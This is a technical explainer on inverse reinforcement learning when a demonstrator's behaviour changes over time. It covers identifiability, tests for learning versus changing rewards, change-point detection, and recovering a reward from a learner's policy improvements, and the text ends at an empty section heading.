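# Inferring the reward of a demonstrator whose behaviour changes over time

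## What is being inferred, and from whom

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) formally introduced it as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Biologists have since used it to understand animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose goal is easier to show than to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

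Most IRL methods assume that the agent behaves in the same way throughout the record. But a driver who has just moved to a city changes her routes over time as she learns which roads jam, even if she wants the same things from a journey. Another driver has known the city for years but has just had a child and now prefers slow streets. To infer what each driver values, an observer has to decide whether the change in routes came from new knowledge or new preferences.

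### From rewards to behaviour

The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose behaviour is recorded, and the observer is whoever infers the reward from that behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in a state $s$ (such as a junction with a certain amount of traffic) and picks an action $a$ (such as a turn). The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each state-action pair. Many methods represent it as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. The features might be minutes, miles and hills, and the weights $w$ measure how much each one matters to the demonstrator. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

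Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and the value of taking a particular action first is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

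Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy with high value under a given reward function.

To run the problem backwards the observer needs a behavioural model, that is, an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The commonest is Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}.$$

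Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The demonstrator picks the better one with probability $e/(e+1)$, which is 73 per cent, and the worse one 27 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 5$ the better option's share is over 99 per cent, and at $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random. The parameter $\beta$ therefore stands for how reliably the demonstrator picks what is good for it. (Authors differ over which $Q$ belongs in the formula: the value under optimal play afterwards, or the value given that the demonstrator will go on choosing noisily.)

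Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions, as Rawat and Rust explain. In their models, the chooser always takes the best option, but partly for passing reasons that the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. An observer can therefore use the rule without assuming that the demonstrator makes mistakes.

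No behavioural model is quite right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to solving much of psychology. People discount the future in ways the standard formula does not capture, and they care about risk. Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not easily solve the problem, and some assumptions are still needed. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who infers the reward and the behavioural model together, favouring the jointly simplest pair, always faces degenerate solutions.

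### Bayesian IRL

Since many reward functions may account for the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed inferring a probability distribution over them. The observer begins with a prior $P(R)$ and multiplies it by the likelihood of each recorded choice:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i} \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s_i,a';R))}.$$

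Suppose someone chooses between an apple and a banana four times, and we consider only two hypotheses: apples are worth 1 and bananas 0, or the reverse. If $\beta = 1$ and the hypotheses start out equally likely, each choice of an apple multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by $e$, about 2.7, and each choice of a banana divides them by $e$. After three apples and one banana, the odds that the person prefers apples are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent.

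The prior expresses what the observer knows about what rewards tend to look like. If most states probably carry little or no reward, a prior that peaks at zero is suitable. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior that ties the rewards of neighbouring states together, reasoning that once the player has picked up the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

The sum is easy to compute with two hypotheses, but if every state has its own unknown reward, the observer has to integrate over a space with as many dimensions as there are states, and no formula gives that integral. $Q$ also depends on the reward through everything the demonstrator might do later, so evaluating the likelihood of even one candidate reward means solving a whole decision problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves from one candidate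 reward to a neighbouring one and accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of their posterior probabilities, in which the normalising constant cancels. It also keeps the current optimal policy and updates it when a move makes it suboptimal, which takes far less computation than solving the problem afresh. They used the average of the samples as the estimate, rather than the single most probable reward, because the posterior typically has several peaks.

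That works for small problems. In large ones, solving for $Q$ can take hours of neural network training, and a sampler would need to do it thousands of times, as Chan and van der Schaar (2021) observe in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace sampling with a variational approximation. They choose a simple family of distributions, in which a network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each state, and train the network to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. A second network learns the $Q$-values at the same time, under a constraint that keeps the two networks consistent. They concede that this is theoretically suspect, since a $Q$-function corresponds to one reward and theirs has to represent a distribution of them.

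### What a fixed policy leaves open

Even an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy exactly cannot infer a unique reward from it, however much computation they use.

The simplest case is a constant. If every action in every state pays 3 more than before, no choice changes. A larger family of changes goes by the name of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Optimal behaviour stays the same. To see why, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $\Phi$ be 10 at a café and 0 everywhere else. A walker who enters the café now gains 9 for entering and pays 10 for leaving one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. If he stays instead, he pays 1 at every step, and those payments also add up to a discounted 9.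 Whatever he does the extra terms cancel, and his behaviour gives the observer no means of telling whether he loves arriving at cafés and hates leaving them or has no feelings about cafés at all. (Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in all states.)

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains. They study a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one whose objective includes a bonus for random choice, and show that for any function $v$ of the state the reward

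$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy $\pi$. The counting is easy to follow. With 10 states and 4 actions the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 10 remain free: one per state. Econometricians had reached essentially the same result by 2002, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the counterpart for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with known $\beta$. They allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, which adds a further freedom: the observer can shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays put.

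How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues show that any of the remaining rewards will do if the observer only wants a policy that is optimal in the same environment. The choice of reward does matter for predicting what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which fit equally well in one environment can imply different behaviour in a new one, and setting $v = 0$ above gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the demonstrator act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. A demonstrator whose reward changes between the two observations does not meet this condition.

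The observer also cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward using choices alone. The Boltzmann rule depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $Q$, so doubling every reward, which doubles every $Q$, and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Options worth 2 and 0 at $\beta = 0.5$ are chosen 73 and 27 per cent of the time, as are options worth 1 and 0 at $\beta = 1$. Estimating $\beta$ therefore requires a calibration reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), meaning a task where the observer already knows what the choices are worth. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes another problem with estimating $\beta$ without one. For simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness, in some settings every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally well once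 $\beta$ was free to adjust.

The trade-off becomes more awkward when the demonstrator changes. If someone's choices grow more consistent from week to week, she may be getting better at choosing or coming to care more about the difference between the options, and under the Boltzmann rule both changes can produce the same data.

### What can change

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise reward and does not act merely to explore. They also assume that its policy is stationary, meaning that it does not vary with time or with what the demonstrator has done and seen before. This second assumption allows the observer to compute the likelihood of each choice from the same policy and multiply the results. The order of the choices therefore does not affect the inference. In the fruit example, a banana followed by three apples gives the same 88 per cent as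 three apples followed by a banana, though most people would take an early banana as a sign of someone trying things out and a late one as a sign of someone tiring of apples.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives several everyday cases in which stationarity fails because the demonstrator is learning. One is a music listener who is learning about her own reward, since she does not know how much she enjoys a genre until she has tried it. Another is a robot operator who knows from the start what he wants the robot to do, but gets quicker as he learns how it moves. The two kinds of learning often occur together, but they affect the inference differently. The listener's early choices reflect wrong guesses about what is good, while the operator's reflect a poor understanding of how to get what he wants. The operator therefore violates an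 assumption economists often make, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities.

In both of these cases the reward stays fixed, but it may also drift. A man who walks to work might care mostly about speed at thirty and gradually come to care mostly about quiet by sixty. Or the reward may switch, as when a taxi driver looks for fares until her shift ends and then drives home. No single weighting of fares against distance from home explains both behaviours. Whether this counts as a switching reward depends partly on what the observer recorded. If the data include whether she is on duty, that can be made part of the state, and a single fixed reward function then explains all her behaviour. Observers need the idea of a regime, a stretch of time in which one reward function applies, mainly when whatever triggers the switch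 is missing from their data.

All four fit into one formula, in which anything that may change carries a time index:

$$\pi_t(a|s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta_t\, Q(s,a;\, b_t, w_t)\big).$$

Here $b_t$ is the demonstrator's belief about its reward at step $t$, and $Q$ is the value it assigns to an action given that belief. When the demonstrator learns about its reward, $b_t$ changes but the true weights stay fixed. When it becomes more skilled, $\beta_t$ rises or its estimate of the transition probabilities used in $Q$ becomes more accurate. The weights $w_t$ change in small steps if the reward drifts and jump if it switches. An observer who let all these quantities vary freely at once could explain any record of behaviour, so every workable method holds most of them fixed and models the rest.

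It is seldom obvious from a record of behaviour which factors to hold fixed. Suppose a listener plays a little more jazz every month. She may be discovering that she likes it, or getting better at finding good recordings. Her taste may be changing, or her circumstances may have changed, for example because she moved in with a jazz musician.

### Three different targets

The choice between these explanations also determines what there is to infer. If the demonstrator is learning, one target is the fixed true reward, the $w$ that the listener would act on if she knew her own taste perfectly. Someone building a recommender would want this $w$ because it covers music that the listener has not yet learned to look for.

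A second possible target is the belief trajectory, $b_1$ to $b_T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a doctor gradually stops prescribing a drug. A historian of medicine may want to know what the doctor believed at the time of each prescription, and have little interest in what truly benefits patients. Belief and true reward can have opposite signs, as when a listener skips all jazz in January because she expects to hate it but would in fact love it. An observer who assumes stationarity and pools the whole year's data gets a near-neutral estimate that matches neither her January belief nor her true reward.

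If the reward itself changes, the target is the sequence $w_1$ to $w_T$ rather than a single true $w$. Which part of the sequence matters depends on the purpose. A recommender needs the latest value, and perhaps a forecast of the next. A biologist studying how an animal alternates between seeking food and seeking water needs the whole sequence and the times of the switches.

### What the observer has to work with

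Often the observer sees only the demonstrator's states and actions, in order. For a stationary demonstrator this is enough to recover the policy, since the share of visits to a junction on which a driver turns left converges to the probability that she turns left. Cao and colleagues rely on this argument, which requires the policy to stay fixed while the observations are collected. If the policy changes after every journey, the observer sees each policy for only one journey, and must combine observations from different times using a model of how one policy leads to the next. Giles and Chan do this by simulation. For each candidate reward, they run an assumed learning rule forward, work out what a learner with that reward would have done at each stage, and compare it with what the demonstrator did.

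Sometimes the demonstrations are labelled by stage of training. An observer might know which ones came from a surgeon's first year and which from her fifth, or have many runs from each of several saved versions of a program. Within a stage the policy is roughly constant, so counting works again, and the labels give the order in which the policies arose.

An observer has the most information when the demonstrator is a program whose policy parameters can be read after every update. There is then no sampling error, and the direction of each update is evidence about the reward that drove it. But Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner who receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as one who receives none but whose initial $Q$-values include the potential $\Phi$. For a broad class of policies, the two behave identically.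 An observer who does not know such a learner's initial $Q$-values therefore cannot tell a shaped reward from the original one by watching it learn.

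## Testing whether the demonstrator changes, and what it costs to assume not

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is stationary can add up all its choices and fit one reward function to the totals. Two examples show what happens if the demonstrator changes. Both have two options, A and B, and β = 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, a demonstrator who picks A with probability $p$ values A more than B by $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

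Suppose a learner splits its first 100 choices evenly between A and B because it does not yet know which is better, then picks A in 90 of its next 100. An observer who pools all 200 choices sees A chosen 140 times and infers a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The later choices alone give ln 9 = 2.20, which is the true gap if the learner knows both options well by then. More data in the same proportions would make the observer more certain without correcting the error. With a hundred times as many choices, the pooled estimate would still be 0.85, but its standard error would fall from about 0.15 to 0.015.

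Another demonstrator knows both options from the start, but its reward reverses halfway. It picks A in 90 of its first 100 choices and 10 of its next 100. Its preference is strong throughout, with a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of A and then 2.20 in favour of B. But the pooled record has 100 choices of each, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent.

Both errors come from treating every choice as an independent draw from one policy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who discover the payoffs of their options by trying them. It points out that a learner's choices violate this assumption, because their distribution shifts as the learner finds out what it likes.

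### Giles and Chan's simulated learners

To see how much the wrong assumption costs in larger problems, Giles and Chan simulated demonstrators, since nobody knows the true reward of a real person. Their stationary demonstrator applies the Boltzmann rule to correct Q-values. Their learners apply it to a table of estimates that starts at zero. After each trajectory (one complete run through the task) a learner revises its estimate for every state-action pair it visited:

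$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{N+1}\,y.$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to that pair and $y$ is a target that depends on the type of learner. For a direct-evaluation learner, $y$ is the sum of the discounted rewards it collected from that point to the end of the run. For a Q-learning learner, $y$ is the next reward plus the learner's current estimate of the value of the state it reached. A parameter λ interpolates between the two, with Q-learning at 0 and direct evaluation at 1.

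The observer simulates the learning rule under each candidate reward. Since the record contains only states and actions, the observer computes the rewards that the candidate would have assigned to each trajectory, then updates the simulated learner on them before moving to the next trajectory.

Giles and Chan were surprised to find that a learner can reveal more about its preferences than a stationary demonstrator can. In their smallest example, action A yields an apple and action B a banana, except that with probability ε the outcomes swap, and the observer wants to know which fruit the demonstrator prefers. At ε = 0.5 the actions have no influence on the fruit. A stationary demonstrator acts on correct values, so it chooses at random whatever its taste, and the observer learns nothing. A learner doesn't yet know that the actions make no difference. Suppose it picks A, gets an apple, and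 moves its estimate for A halfway towards the reward. With β = 1, it will pick A again 62 per cent of the time if apples are worth 1 to it, and 38 per cent of the time if they are worth −1, so its second choice is evidence of its taste. When ε is small, the stationary demonstrator is more informative, because its actions have predictable results and a learner's first choice carries no information.

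Watching a demonstrator learn can also let an observer distinguish between reward functions that a fixed policy could not. Giles and Chan tested this on a problem with four states and three actions. They used potential shaping to derive three reward functions from a fourth, so a stationary demonstrator would behave identically under all four. After 500 trajectories from a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward had converged to 1. Wiewiora's result implies that this works only because the observer knows that the learner's estimates start at zero.

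Giles and Chan then used a slippery five-by-five grid with one hole and two reward squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, giving 25 candidate rewards. The Q-learning demonstrator could be more informative than the stationary one at β = 2 but was less informative at β = 10. In randomly generated problems with three to six states, single trajectories from the Q-learner carried less information than the stationary demonstrator's, but 200 of them together carried more. Their explanation is that a stationary demonstrator repeatedly gives very informative evidence of what a near-optimal run looks like, while a learner's changes of behaviour give many smaller pieces of evidence about how much it liked each of its recent runs. Direct-evaluation learners were most informative early on, when few past experiences could account for a change.

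None of this helps an observer who ignores the learning. In the grid, every candidate reward starts with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 trajectories from a Q-learner with β = 2, an observer who assumed a stationary demonstrator gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. Treating a stationary demonstrator as a learner hurt inference about as much. The earliest trajectories misled the observer most, and inference improved as the learner's policy settled. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting demonstrators rehearse before recording begins.

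Getting the details of the learning rule wrong generally caused less error than assuming no learning. When the demonstrator learned with λ = 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8. Only the largest mismatches lowered this probability to about what it was when the observer assumed no learning, and it still stayed above 4 per cent.

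These examples are small, with at most 25 candidate rewards. The observer always knew β, and the mistaken learning rules came from the same family as the correct ones. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in a similar way. Their results are good evidence that ignoring learning can make an inference badly wrong, but weaker evidence that a roughly correct learning rule would be enough to infer a person's reward.

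### Looking for change before modelling it

Before choosing a learning rule, an observer can check whether the demonstrator's policy changed at all. The check should compare choices made in the same states. A driver with a fixed policy who commutes in January and goes to the coast in July will turn left at different rates in the two months, because she meets different junctions. The environment may also have changed, which the observer can test separately because the record contains the states that followed each action.

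The simplest procedure is to refit the reward on windows:

1. Cut the record into consecutive windows. If something happened that might have changed behaviour, cut there. It might be a new clinical guideline, as in an example that Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, give in their work on liver allocation.
2. Fit a reward to each window separately, with the same features, the same prior and the same β.
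3. Compare the estimates, taking their uncertainty into account. In the learner example the two halves give gaps of 0 and 2.20, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.33, so they lie more than five standard errors apart.
4. Move the cuts and repeat, to make sure the difference does not depend on where they fell.

*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a robot to detect changes in a person's intent while working alongside them. The robot maintains a belief about the person's reward parameters and updates it with IRL estimates from short windows of recent behaviour. It treats a sharp divergence between successive beliefs as a change of intent. The method handles both gradual drift and sudden changes of goal. In a simulated environment, it tracked changing rewards and identified changes of intent, and a robot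 teammate could use the estimates to improve the team's performance.

The length of the window is difficult to choose. Suppose the observer uses the most recent $n$ choices of the demonstrator whose reward reverses. While its behaviour is steady at 90/10, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{0.09\,n}$. After the reversal, the estimate changes sign only when new choices fill half the window.

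| Window (choices) | Standard error of the gap | Choices after the reversal before the estimate changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.67 | about 13 |
| 100 | 0.33 | about 50 |
| 400 | 0.17 | about 200 |

Halving the noise quadruples the delay. Very short windows can also make the estimated gap infinite if the observer uses no prior, because the demonstrator may never pick B. For a demonstrator at 90/10, this happens in 7 per cent of windows of 25 choices.

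Instead of using a fixed window, an observer can gradually give old data less weight. Algorithms that update a reward estimate in small steps usually shrink the steps over time so that the estimate settles. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the step size constant, so the estimate can follow a reward that jumps at unknown times without a model of the jumps. The same compromise applies to the step size, since larger steps follow a jump faster but make the estimate noisier.

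### Held-out choices and change points

A model with a separate reward for each window will always fit the data at least as well as a model with a single reward, because it has more parameters to adjust. An observer can correct for this by holding out some choices, fitting each model to the rest, and comparing the log-probabilities the models assign to the held-out choices. In the learner example, with 100 held-out choices taken equally from the two halves, a model with two rewards would score about 10 log units higher on average than a model with one, a likelihood ratio of more than 20,000. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses held-out likelihood to compare models of demonstrators who switch goals.

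If the observer holds back choices scattered through the record, the comparison measures how well each model describes what happened. Holding back only the final choices measures forecasting instead, and a model with a separate reward for each window can then only carry its last reward forward.

Windows with arbitrary boundaries will often straddle a change, and change-point detection estimates the boundaries as well. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, in *CHAMP*, developed a version that suits IRL because it needs only a way of fitting a model to a stretch of data. It scores a segment of $n$ observations by

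$$\text{maximum log-likelihood} - \tfrac{1}{2}k\ln n,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The second term is a penalty, known as the Bayesian information criterion, that stops the algorithm from cutting the data into ever smaller pieces. For the learner, one segment of 200 choices scores −124.8, and two segments of 100 score −106.4 in total. The two-segment account wins by 18 units. Even after subtracting about 5 units because the cut could have fallen in any of 199 places, the evidence for a change is very strong.

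At each new observation, the algorithm considers every earlier time at which the latest change could have happened. For each candidate time, it fits a model to the data since then and combines the model's score with the best score for the earlier data and a prior on segment length. After the last observation, it traces the best choices backwards to recover all the change points. To limit computation, it can keep only a fixed number of candidates. It also imposes a minimum segment length, because a model can fit two or three observations perfectly without capturing a real pattern. Niekum and colleagues chose a bell-shaped prior on segment length because the usual geometric prior favours short segments and encourages false splits. If the algorithm finds too many or too few segments, the user can adjust the prior's mean.

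In two tests on artificial data with five segments, the method found the correct number of changes in all 100 trials of each test and placed every change within two time steps of its true position. Recorded behaviour is harder to segment than these data, which were plain random numbers with changing mean or variance. In one of the tests, the prior mean also equalled the true average segment length.

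Change-point IRL applies the same idea with a reward function as the model for each segment. If the observer knows the number of regimes, dynamic programming can find the best set of boundaries exactly by building the best division of a long record from the best divisions of shorter ones. But this requires fitting a reward to every possible segment, which for 200 demonstrations means solving 20,100 IRL problems. If the number of regimes is unknown, the observer can add regimes one at a time until the fit stops improving much, though there is often no obvious place to stop. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary over a finite horizon and selects among the many that fit by favouring a simple structure (sparse or low-rank).

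If the observer has to react while the behaviour is still going on, a sequential test is faster than a window. In the classic one, Page's CUSUM, the observer keeps a running total of the log of how many times likelier each new choice is after the suspected change than before it, and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the observer declares a change. For a reversal from 90/10 to 10/90, each choice of B adds 2.20 and each choice of A subtracts 2.20. With a threshold of 6.5, the alarm comes on average about four choices after the reversal, and false alarms occur about once in a thousand choices. A window of 100 choices takes about 50 choices to change sign. CUSUM is faster because the observer knows in advance what behaviour after the change will look like. An observer who does not know has to try several possibilities or estimate it along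 the way.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detecting a change and deciding how to respond to it as separate steps. One possible response is to discard everything before the change. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this repeatedly as data arrive. It tests the data since the last detected change, moves the starting point forward if it finds another change, and otherwise lets the data accumulate. Dropping the earlier data is sensible if the old reward no longer applies, but if the demonstrator is a learner, it discards the early reactions that Giles and Chan found so informative.

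### Learning and changing rewards can look the same

The right response therefore depends on why behaviour changed, which cannot be determined from the behaviour alone. The earlier demonstrator, which moves from 50/50 to 90/10, could be a learner with a fixed reward gap of 2.20 that at first believed the options to be equal. It could also be an expert that was indifferent and then came to value A by 2.20 more than the other option. Every recorded choice has the same probability under both explanations, so no amount of data and no held-out comparison can distinguish them.

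The construction works for any sequence of choice probabilities $\pi_t$ between A and B. An expert whose reward changes produces the sequence if its reward gap at each step $t$ is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\pi_t(A)/\pi_t(B))$. A learner produces the same sequence if it received private information that led it to believe in that gap at each step. This includes the reversal from 90/10 to 10/90, since the learner may have started with a strong and mistaken belief in A. The observer can rule out some of these explanations only by restricting how the learner learns or what it could have seen.

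*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) reports related results in economics for agents who share the same beliefs and make finitely many recorded choices. If the model can explain the choices, it can explain them with a state of the world that never changes. The analyst also cannot test whether the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from Bayesian updating.

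*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) shows that richer data can help distinguish learning about a fixed taste from a change in taste. Its analyst observes a large population over several periods, and so knows how often people who first chose brand y over brand x do so again. A Bayesian learner cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction, because she would already have changed it. So if people are learning about a fixed taste, a sizeable share of those who chose y must choose it again. If their tastes change, they could all abandon y together, as they might abandon ice cream for soup in winter. The test is hard to use in IRL, where the observer often has only one demonstrator. The model also excludes learning by trying things, because past choices do not affect what people learn.

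The ambiguity may not matter for predicting the next few choices, since the current gap is 2.20 under both accounts of the 50/50 to 90/10 demonstrator. It matters more to someone who wants to influence or judge the choices. Better information at the start would have changed the learner's early choices but not the expert's. To recover a learner's fixed reward, an observer has to assume something about how the learner learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out, for two such assumptions, when guarantees are possible and when they are not.

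### Evidence from outside the record

If the observer also knows what feedback the demonstrator received, it can check whether the demonstrator's choices respond to that feedback. A diner who is learning about restaurants should return less often after a bad meal and more often after a good one. If her taste is drifting for some other reason, her choices will shift whether the meals were good or bad. An experimenter can also withhold the outcomes for a while. A learner's policy should then stay the same because it has little to learn from, whereas a drifting reward will keep drifting. But some feedback changes the reward itself. Someone who has just eaten three apples may want a banana, however good the apples were.

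The observer can also ask the demonstrator questions, as Basu, Bıyık and colleagues do in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* to learn how people's preferences shift in response to the behaviour of those around them. In an experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose between lotteries over five rounds, and their choices became more consistent. The experimenters then showed them lotteries they had chosen in the first and last rounds, without saying which was which, and asked which they preferred. On average, 71 per cent of the answers favoured the last choice and 25.5 per cent the first. The paper takes this as a sign that people had been learning their own preferences. But someone whose taste had changed would also prefer her latest choice, so the answers support learning mainly because tastes seem unlikely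 to change much within one experiment. Asking people whether the early choice had been a mistake at the time would test this more directly.

Repeating an earlier situation can help an observer tell learning from a change in what the demonstrator wants, without relying on what people say. If a rat goes for water when thirsty and for food when hungry, making it thirsty again brings back the old behaviour, while a rat that has learned where the better food is will usually keep using what it learned. This works less well for slow drift, because a man who over thirty years has come to prefer quiet streets will not revert either. An unfamiliar environment may help there, since he can look for quiet streets from his first day in a new city, while a driver whose routes improved because she learned which roads jam has to start again. Moving would not separate learning from a change of taste in the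 listener who discovered that she likes jazz, because she would take that discovery with her. For her, the observer needs to know what she had heard before each choice.

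## Recovering a fixed reward from the steps by which a learner improves

Suppose the observer has concluded that the demonstrator is learning and that its reward is fixed. The learner's early policies may be poor and its last one still mediocre, so no single policy reveals its reward. But if the observer knows the rule by which the learner improves, it can infer the reward from the change between successive policies, by looking for the reward that would have led from the old policy to the new one.

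In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduce the problem with a story. Bob, who doesn't speak Japanese, watches Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Alice stops once she can beat her grandfather, who is no expert. Bob could copy her and play about as well as she does, but if he works out from her corrections what counts as winning, he may come to play better than both Alice and her grandfather.

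### Inverting a soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume a learner that gets a bonus for choosing randomly, which keeps it exploring. The value it assigns to an action under its current policy $\pi_1$ is

$$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[Q^{\pi_1}(s',a') - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_1(a'|s')\Big],$$

where $a'$ is the next action under $\pi_1$. The learner then adopts a new policy by applying the Boltzmann rule to these values:

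$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^{\pi_1}(s,a))}{Z(s)}.$$

This update is called a soft policy improvement. The values are calculated as if the learner kept following $\pi_1$ after the current action, so $\pi_2$ is better than $\pi_1$ but usually not yet optimal.

To invert the step, take logarithms:

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_2(a|s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s).$$

The left side is something the observer can know. It differs from the learner's values only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state, and subtracting such an amount from $Q$ is equivalent to potential shaping of the reward. So $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi_2$ is exactly the value function of $\pi_1$ under a shaped reward $\bar r$. Putting it into the equation for $Q^{\pi_1}$ and solving for the reward gives

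$$\bar r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big[\ln \pi_2(a|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over actions chosen by $\pi_1$. It is zero in a state where the learner did not change its policy and grows with the size of the change.

The log-probability measures how good the action looked to the learner, including its future consequences. The learner undervalued those consequences because it expected to keep making its old mistakes. The KL term corrects for this. A large policy change in the next state means that the old policy was doing badly there, so the formula adds the resulting loss back to the action's reward.

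A small example illustrates the correction. A learner first goes north or south, and neither move gives a reward. North leads to a room with two doors, which give rewards of 2 and −2. South leads to a room where both doors give 0. The run ends when the learner takes a door. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the learner begins by choosing at random everywhere. Under random choice the two rooms have equal value, so after one improvement the learner still goes north half the time. In the north room it now picks the better door 98 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence there is 1.33. The recovered reward is $\ln 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1.33 = 0.50$ for going north and $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for going south. An agent that optimises the recovered rewards, with the same bonus for randomness, goes north 77 per cent of the time, just as it would under the true rewards, even though neither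 policy that the observer saw went north more often than south.

The observer can thus find the optimal policy from one improvement by a learner whose own policy is far from optimal. But the observer still knows the reward only up to shaping, as with a stationary expert, and watching further improvements doesn't help. A soft policy improvement produces the same new policy under a reward and a shaped version of it, so two learners with those rewards and the same starting policy would have the same policy at every later step. An observer could tell the two rewards apart with Giles and Chan's learners because they carried over estimates that had started at zero, whereas this learner evaluates its policy exactly at every step. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can search for a state-only reward that explains $\bar r$, which leaves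 only a constant undetermined.

The formula requires both policies, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, and $\beta$. A mistake about $\beta$ is the least harmful, because it only rescales the reward.

Jacq and colleagues checked the formula in a small grid where the learner's policies were known. The learner's random starting policy scored −19.7, and its first improved policy scored 0.72. An observer that optimised the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible.

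### Working from trajectories

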